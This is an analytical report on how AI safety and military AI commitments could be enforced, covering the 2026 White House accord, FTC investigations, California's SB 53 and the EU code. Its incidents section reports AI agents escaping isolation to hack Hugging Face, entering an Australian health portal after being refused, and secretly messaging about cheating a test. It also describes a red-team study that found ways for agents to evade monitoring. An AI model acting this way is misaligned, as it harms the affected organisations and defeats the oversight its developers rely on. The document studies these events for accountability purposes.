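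The case on well-defined uses is perhaps the strongest. If officers expected Maven to check the age of the intelligence, and Maven's maker expected the officers to check it, nobody had made the system's purpose clear enough. But the Pentagon might have issued correct instructions that some staff ignored. The 60% figure is also weak evidence, because the declaration sets no minimum accuracy and the reported failure at Minab was an outdated record, not a misread image.

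Outsiders could easily detect the strike, but they had more trouble finding out how the military had chosen the target. They learned about that from leaks, satellite images and investigative journalism, and no military AI pledge gave them a right to the records. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, a charge the US government denies. The finding rests on the law of war, which applies whether or not a military uses AI.

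*Pathways to Action* would have been more relevant, because it covers audit trails and investigations after an operation. But a state could follow that advice and keep every result secret. A more useful pledge would require states to publish a short statement within a fixed period after any strike that killed many civilians. The statement could include the date a human last checked the target and whether software had recommended that target. This would reveal little about a system's abilities, and anyone could see the breach if a state published nothing.

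### What the promises of 2026 would need

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. They wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models crossed certain thresholds.

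The call did not set any thresholds or create the institution. It could not bind companies, because only political leaders had signed it. If an American developer released a model without an independent evaluation, none of the 22 leaders would have broken a promise. Before anyone could identify a violator, governments would have to make the proposed tests mandatory, specify which models they covered, and give an evaluator the right to inspect those models.

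The most important countries, including the United States, China, Britain and France, did not sign the joint statement. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that Japan and India did not sign either. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But he told Politico that its place within the UN should be left undecided so that nobody would reject it over that question alone, according to Enikos' *AI*. The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

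Military use could create another gap. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, note that the UN governs military AI separately from civilian AI. Its new scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI cover only non-military uses. An institution limited to civilian AI could examine a commercial model before release without seeing how an army later used it. The military reportedly used one such model, Claude, for targeting.

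Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account of the talks was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

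Without a joint text, either government can deny making a particular promise. A text would also have to define what counts as a military decision and what a human must do to be involved in one. By Cooper's account, the Minab strike would have satisfied a simple requirement for human involvement, because a person made the final decision.

A stronger rule would require the person approving a strike to have enough time to judge the target, recent evidence about it, and the authority to refuse. The opening attack on Iran averaged a target about every 86 seconds. Many people could have worked on targets at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each, but it does show why a signature at the end of the process proves little about human control. Each government would also have to record the decision and show part of the record to someone on the other side or to a third party both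 trusted.

Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

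The compact has no signatories yet, so nobody can violate it. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than one whose declaration neither has joined, but also makes vague wording more likely. Disclosure is probably the easiest part to make precise, because governments could define a serious incident, choose a body to receive reports and set a deadline. "Human oversight" would take much more work to define, and any exception for national security would need limits if the compact were to cover military systems.

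### The case for signing anyway

The best argument from defenders of these non-binding texts is that governments need shared terms before they can agree on rules, and that discussing the texts helps them find those terms. Defenders do not claim that the texts can punish anyone. For more than a decade, governments have met under a UN-backed weapons convention to debate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Bruun and colleagues report that most states in these talks came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025. States still disagreed about whether the law already required such control, but a shared phrase at least lets them identify that disagreement. The United States argued that the law did not require it, while Austria and Pakistan argued that it did.

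The Political Declaration could be useful inside armed forces. A military lawyer can cite its measure on automation bias when an officer wants to approve a target too quickly, and an internal auditor can ask to see the list of approved uses. These checks might prevent some mistakes, though outsiders would never hear about them.

Contact between governments is another benefit. In March 2024, the State Department hosted the first meeting of the declaration's supporters, which drew 161 people from 60 countries and led to plans for three working groups. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain* describes an unofficial dialogue between Chinese and American experts that has run since October 2019. After the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and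 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help if one side mistook a malfunctioning system for an attack. It could help even if no one could prove that a rule had been broken, so the difficulty of detecting violations matters less here than it does for deterrence.

Whether these texts will lead to binding law, as hoped, is harder to assess. Sweijs and Romansky describe how a few advocates first promote a norm, others follow once enough important states accept it, and governments eventually take it for granted. They also warn that some states may endorse a norm for their reputation without changing what they do. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, criticised the 2023 Call to Action more sharply, telling Courthouse News that its extra language obscured the way towards a binding agreement.

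Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a major treaty is unlikely in the short term and urges governments and industry to pursue pragmatic dialogue in the meantime, Yang reports in the South China Morning Post. His view is a good reason to continue the talks, but not to expect them to produce law by themselves.

Some governments want to go further. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument on autonomous weapons based on the draft under discussion, though they did not specify whether it should be binding. The United States supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but opposed the next one in 2025. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a separate resolution on military AI, with the United States and Russia among the five against. The resolution's main practical step was to hold three days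 of informal talks.

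## The September 2026 White House commitment: self-policing with outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six American companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The companies promised to hire their own inspectors while governments were still debating who should inspect AI models. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta).

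### What the six companies signed

Trump published the accord, one page of text and one of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promised to:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
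2. "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended
4. designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find

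The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord set no deadlines, required no public reports and attached no consequences to a breach. It also did not define "robust" or say who would qualify as an auditor. It asked companies to fix problems but, unlike the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had already joined, it did not mention risk thresholds or a halt to development.

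The text lists no exception for competition or national security, but a company has little need for one because it decides for itself what counts as a robust control.

The strictest clause commits the companies to a result. They promised to "ensure" that their models do not get into other systems in unintended ways. A company could not excuse an incident by saying it was unintended, because the clause specifically rules out unintended access. Under a literal reading, a single serious incident would break the promise.

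### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The comparison to a constitution is poor, since courts apply the American constitution but nobody has the authority to apply the accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

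A "morally binding" commitment could still have a practical effect. The executives signed in their own names, so breaking it would embarrass them personally as well as their companies. An executive who hid an incident could hardly claim not to have known about the commitment.

The president could also punish a company politically, for example by criticising it in public or favouring its rivals for government contracts. Trump told reporters that when people did not use frontier models for good, "we are going to nab them". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims. The agencies he named deal with crimes and foreign threats, which do not include failing to hire an auditor.

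Political punishment is an unreliable deterrent because it depends on one person's goodwill. A company on good terms with the White House might escape it, while one out of favour might be punished for a trivial lapse. Trump had praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and continued to oppose federal legislation, so in September they had little reason to expect harsh treatment. He said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

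### The incidents, and how long they stayed hidden

The clause about hacking followed several incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got into systems without permission. The two best-documented cases involved OpenAI.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after the portal refused it access.

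The dates for the first case come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and those for the second from Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access began | 10 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovered its models' role | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
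| The public learned of the incident | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |

Hugging Face had enough security expertise to notice the intrusion, and disclosed it three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. The Australian government learned about the access only because OpenAI told it 84 days later.

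OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Australian access, which might be an honest failure of monitoring. The next 30 days are harder to excuse, because by then the company knew. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the incident. OpenAI had faster ways to reach the government, but it eventually gave notice through a public mailbox meant for researchers who find security flaws, which further delayed the news reaching ministers.

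Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models had reached patient records. The Australian government may have caused some of the delay in the final 13 days before the public announcement, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries within the government.

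In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI commendably disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, but it had missed an earlier chance to act. In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, one of its teams had seen agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the incident.

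Outsiders then had to press for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report three days after the disclosure but gave no date, and that Brockman had avoided journalists' questions the day before. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, who runs the company OpenAI's models had attacked, asked OpenAI to release the details so others in the industry could study them.

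OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, described the missed signs frankly and called the incident a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI had known about the Australian access for 15 days by then, but Australia did not learn of it until 15 days later.

Other signatories also had incidents. Google acknowledged on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached outside systems, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident. At least four of the six signatories had therefore admitted to the kind of behaviour that the accord's first point rules out. The other two may not have been more careful, because a company that monitors its models poorly will find fewer incidents to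 report.

The accord came together in about a week. Zuckerberg discussed worries about AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and that Huang helped bring companies on board. The companies therefore largely wrote their own commitments.

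### What each layer could reveal, and who could hide it

**Internal controls** could reveal that a model is dangerous or doing something it should not, but the staff who run the controls, or their managers, could withhold the findings. A company could also avoid bad findings by monitoring less. Controls on models are much worse at revealing misconduct by people. A system that monitors a model's behavior would not detect an executive's decision to skip a safety test.

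The internal team could discover that a control is missing or that managers ignored a warning. A good team might have connected what OpenAI's staff saw in May with the security problem in July. But the accord does not specify what powers the word "empower" gives the team. The team has no stated right to stop a training run, and nothing protects its members if they embarrass the executives who set their pay. Its best way to bypass those executives is to raise problems with the board committee that is supposed to receive its reports.

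The outside auditor could find that the company's account of its own safeguards is false. The accord requires the auditor's reports to go to the board committee but doesn't require anyone to publish them. The company also chooses and pays the auditor and negotiates what the auditor may see, so it can prevent a finding by leaving a subject out of the contract.

The auditor also has to judge whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer that plans to monitor only a tenth of its training runs could pass the audit by monitoring that tenth well. Chemical industry auditors had a similar task when they certified members' management systems, and pollution did not measurably fall.

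**The board committee** could learn that executives had hidden a problem from the directors. It is the only body in the accord with access to a serious penalty, since a board can usually replace the chief executive. But directors are responsible for the company's interests and may decide to fix a problem quietly rather than announce it. If one shareholder controls the votes that elect the board, even independent directors may hesitate to challenge them.

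Four layers are much better than one only if they can fail independently. Suppose the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the auditor each reported half of all failures to the committee, independently of one another. The committee would then hear about seven in eight failures. But if all three relied on the same monitoring records, and those records captured only half of the failures, the committee would hear about at most half, however diligent everyone was.

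The accord would therefore deter a manager who hides something from the board more than it would deter a company whose board prefers silence. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection, p, may rise for individual managers. An auditor's discovery also counts as detection for the company, but an auditor who cannot publish has little power to have the company penalised. The chance of a penalty, q, then depends on leaks, lawsuits or the company's own disclosures.

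Some of those penalties already exist outside the accord. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action suit in California over the Hugging Face incident, under a state computer fraud law. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The companies probably worry more about those risks than about a moral obligation.

### How much access outside auditors get

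Under the accord, the auditor and the company agree on what access the auditor gets. Two signatories announced their terms that autumn, and the details of those terms matter far more than the label "independent".

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that test or study AI models.

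| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
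| Delay | None announced | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic's arrangement looks better suited to finding unexpected problems, because a visitor who can read internal discussions may come across a worry that no contract would have listed. OpenAI's arrangement brings in a wider range of skills, and four organisations are harder to pressure than one. But an agreed scope can leave gaps, particularly for an incident like the one in July, which crossed the boundaries between training, testing and computer security.

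The limits on publication could matter more than they seem to. Developers have good reasons to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but they could also remove the one paragraph that makes a finding alarming. As a simple safeguard, the assessor could state publicly whether the redactions changed the report's meaning. Delays pose a similar problem, because a warning about a model is of little use after a newer model has replaced it.

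Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners overstates the power and independence of METR's staff. Bank examiners work for a government regulator that can order changes, and a bank cannot remove them. METR's staff can only report what they find, and they have access because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so the company still decides how much each evaluator can see and publish.

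METR's role in both arrangements lets its staff learn good practice at one company and look for it at the other. It also shows how few organisations can do this work. METR would lose a great deal if either company shut it out, so it has a reason to be tactful.

Even so, the best evidence for outside auditors comes from METR's work at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026), published on 22 October, describes a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents by two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a kind of training by trial and error.

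A gap like that would deprive every later layer of the accord of the information it needs. OpenAI has since announced that it monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It had its own reasons to improve after July, so the researchers may not deserve all the credit. Still, outsiders found a specific weakness and published it, and the company responded, which none of the earlier White House commitments had provided for.

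### A first step, or less than the companies already do?

Supporters do not claim the accord is complete. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and the text anticipates legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves important questions open. The case for it rests largely on flexibility, since companies can choose auditors who understand their systems and change the controls as models change.

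The accord could also help legislators write a better law. If six companies try different kinds of audit, legislators could see which ones find real problems. This would be more likely if the companies had to publish their auditors' findings, since legislators cannot learn much from confidential reports.

Legislation was also a long way off when the companies signed. Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report and that consensus had been hard to reach. With Congress divided and the president opposed, a voluntary promise may have been the most anyone could get, but it may also have made a law seem less urgent.

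Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. He told NPR, as quoted by Duball, that the only way to reduce the harm was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. The accord does not limit how fast the companies may advance or make them pay when their models hurt others.

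The accord contains little that was new for two of its signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the review of the July incident, and had let METR and Redwood investigate before anyone signed the accord. Anthropic's own policy already provided for outside reviews in some circumstances. The accord also omits the public reports that both companies had promised in 2023.

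The accord calls for more change from xAI, which had weakened its framework's promise of outside testing a year earlier. If xAI now hires a competent auditor and gives that person real access, the accord will have achieved something. Its value is therefore better judged by the behaviour of the companies that had the weakest checks in September than by that of the average signatory.

A shared standard could also favour large companies. The six signatories agreed to write best practices together, and legislators might later copy them into law. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford several auditors and a specialised board committee, while a start-up may not have an independent director. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the requirements only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train.

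The list of signatories doesn't quite support the idea that the accord is a club for incumbents, however. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*), and both can ignore the accord without obvious consequences. Their absence weakens the accord more than any advantage the signatories might gain, because two of the world's largest technology companies have not promised to hire an auditor.

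### What has happened since

The Trump administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability".

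On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced the deadlines that the accord had lacked. The White House now listed Musk's company as SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
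| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement appears |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping the accord | Whether the company reports a meeting |

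The dates are an improvement. If a company has announced no roadmap by 1 January, it will clearly have missed a deadline, just as six Seoul signatories failed to publish a safety framework. None of the deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so no company had yet missed one.

The promises remain voluntary, and some of the new wording is weak. The companies will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls must monitor models around "critical areas", but IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported that the parties had not yet fully defined those areas.

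The commitment sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the first board meeting, barely enough time to learn how a frontier developer operates. The directors may therefore have little more than the company's own account when they review its compliance.

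## When law enforces a voluntary promise: the FTC, California and the European Union

Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the White House accord. But a company that signs a public promise also tells its customers how it behaves, and American consumer law may treat that statement as deceptive if it is untrue. California goes further and requires large AI developers to follow the safety rules they publish. The European Union imposes its own safety duties and accepts a voluntary code as one way to meet them.

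### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it must show that:

- the company said, omitted or did something that was likely to mislead consumers
- a consumer could have drawn the false conclusion while acting reasonably
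- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any customer actually believed the claim.

Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model for hacking ability before release, then skips the test for one model. The FTC would have a strong case, because the claim is specific and a business choosing a supplier could reasonably rely on it. The FTC almost certainly couldn't act against "We care deeply about safety", since the law treats such general boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable person takes as fact. Many AI commitments fall in between. A promise of "robust" red-teaming would be deceptive if the company did none, but the FTC would struggle to challenge a company that did a little.

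Materiality could also be an obstacle for the FTC. The agency generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material, but a company can rebut that presumption with evidence. A developer could argue that hardly anyone chose its chatbot because the company had promised to test whether the chatbot would help with biological weapons. Similarly, the British share-price evidence showed that customers reacted much less when a company harmed strangers.

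A company can also avoid deception by changing its promise openly before it acts. Anthropic announced the change when it withdrew its general commitment to pause, so customers who signed up afterwards had no such promise to rely on.

The first penalty is often mild. The FTC usually cannot use its general powers to fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended one method the agency had used to recover consumers' money. The agency can instead obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A developer that breaks a promise for the first time might therefore face little more than legal fees and supervision, but violating the resulting order could bring ruinous fines.

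Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, thinks this power could make the September accord enforceable, because the companies made their promises in public. He also notes that much is unsettled, including whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. The accord's vague wording would make most breaches hard to prove. Its December deadlines would be easier to enforce, because a company that claimed to have hired an auditor when it had not would be making a plainly false statement.

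### What the FTC has done so far

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

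Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The responses would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Outsiders have rarely been able to make that comparison for AI commitments, because they usually had only the company's public account.

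The inquiry may still produce nothing. In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a similar demand, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit has described. It sought OpenAI's public statements about its products' capabilities and risks, and any research on what consumers understood. No public enforcement action appears to have followed. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force. He has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, but the president he serves has praised the industry's self-policing.

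### California's duty to follow your own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, does not depend on whether consumers cared about a promise. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its fullest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights.

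The company still chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but the law makes it liable for failing to follow them or for making a materially false statement about its compliance. Several disputes over the Seoul commitments would be judged differently under these rules, although most happened before the law took effect.

| Earlier dispute | What SB 53 requires | What a company could still argue |
|---|---|---|
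| Google's first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after release | A report before or at the time of deployment | That it released the model mainly to evaluate it, which does not count as deployment |
| xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks without clear reasons | Published reasons within 30 days of a material change | That the change was not material |
| xAI released a model that exceeded its own dishonesty limit | Compliance with the published framework | That the framework only said xAI "may" use the limit |
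| OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over what a "High" rating required | Compliance with the published framework | That its reading is correct, but a judge could now decide |

The last row matters most, because no one in the voluntary system could settle such a dispute. The law excuses a false statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework might escape a penalty for claiming to have followed it but still owe one for not following it.

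The law's incident-reporting requirement is narrower than it first appears. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

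OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing anyone or causing damage on that scale, so whether OpenAI had to report the incident would depend on the deception clause. An independent review described in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about cheating on a test. Critics could argue that this deception was reportable because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. OpenAI could deny that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

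Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A court could later examine that version, which makes this exception harder to abuse than the secrecy clauses in the military AI declarations.

### Who checks the framework

SB 53 makes violations more likely to be detected. It protects certain employees who report them, requires companies to regularly summarize the risks from models they use internally, and gives the attorney general a reason to look for violations. In late 2025 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

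California's law requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, an earlier version would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed that requirement.

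New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that an audit requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the governor signed the act in December 2025. RAISE covers roughly the same companies as SB 53 but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. In announcing the deal, the governor's office gave maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and an effective date of 1 January 2027.

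Illinois kept the requirement that developers use outside auditors in the law it enacted in mid-2026. Companies may find it simplest to apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, and George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many to do so.

Two California bills from 2026 again address who is fit to audit AI. AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns independent risk assessments. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September, while they awaited a decision by Governor Gavin Newsom (Nair, 2026). By early October Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* did not name them, so they may not be these two.

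The September accord never specified who qualifies as an auditor, and standards for auditors would fill that gap. But they would not help much if auditors only had to confirm that a company had followed an undemanding framework. The chemical industry's audits probably failed for that reason.

### Europe's code: voluntary to sign, with binding duties underneath

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on everyone who offers general-purpose AI models in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts worked with more than a thousand participants to draft a Code of Practice and published the final text in July 2025.

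Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet those duties. Companies that refuse to sign have to show this some other way, and the European Commission has said that they may receive more requests for information.

The code does not give signatories immunity. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, and the final version kept that principle. The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the code, but it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

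| Company | Position when the Commission published its list in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not on the list |

Meta refused to sign the European code but still has to meet the Act's requirements, whereas Microsoft and Amazon could decline to sign the September accord, an ordinary code, without any such obligation. Mistral had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments, but it signed the European code, which requires signatories to adopt one if they develop the most powerful models. The code lets them give the full framework to the Commission without publishing it, so the public may learn less than regulators do.

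The European code is more demanding than the American state laws in some respects. According to CSIS, the code requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It also sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI told Australia about its agent's access to the Medicare portal 30 days after discovering it. The five-day deadline applies to reports to regulators, not victims, but it shows how much faster a company could reasonably be expected to act.

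### What the penalties could deter

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion would gain $40 million from a breach, for example by skipping a promised test and launching early. SB 53's penalty provision lets only the attorney general sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is (Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025)). The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, so this developer could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

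The penalty deters the breach if p × q × (1 − e) × L is more than the $40 million gain. The overall chance of punishment, after allowing for exceptions, must therefore be greater than the gain divided by the penalty.

| Penalty for one violation | Overall chance needed | Chance of detection and of penalty, if equal and no exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum: $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% | None is high enough |
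| EU maximum: $1.5 billion | More than 2.7% | More than 16% each |
| EU fine at a twentieth of the maximum: $75 million | More than 53% | More than 73% each |

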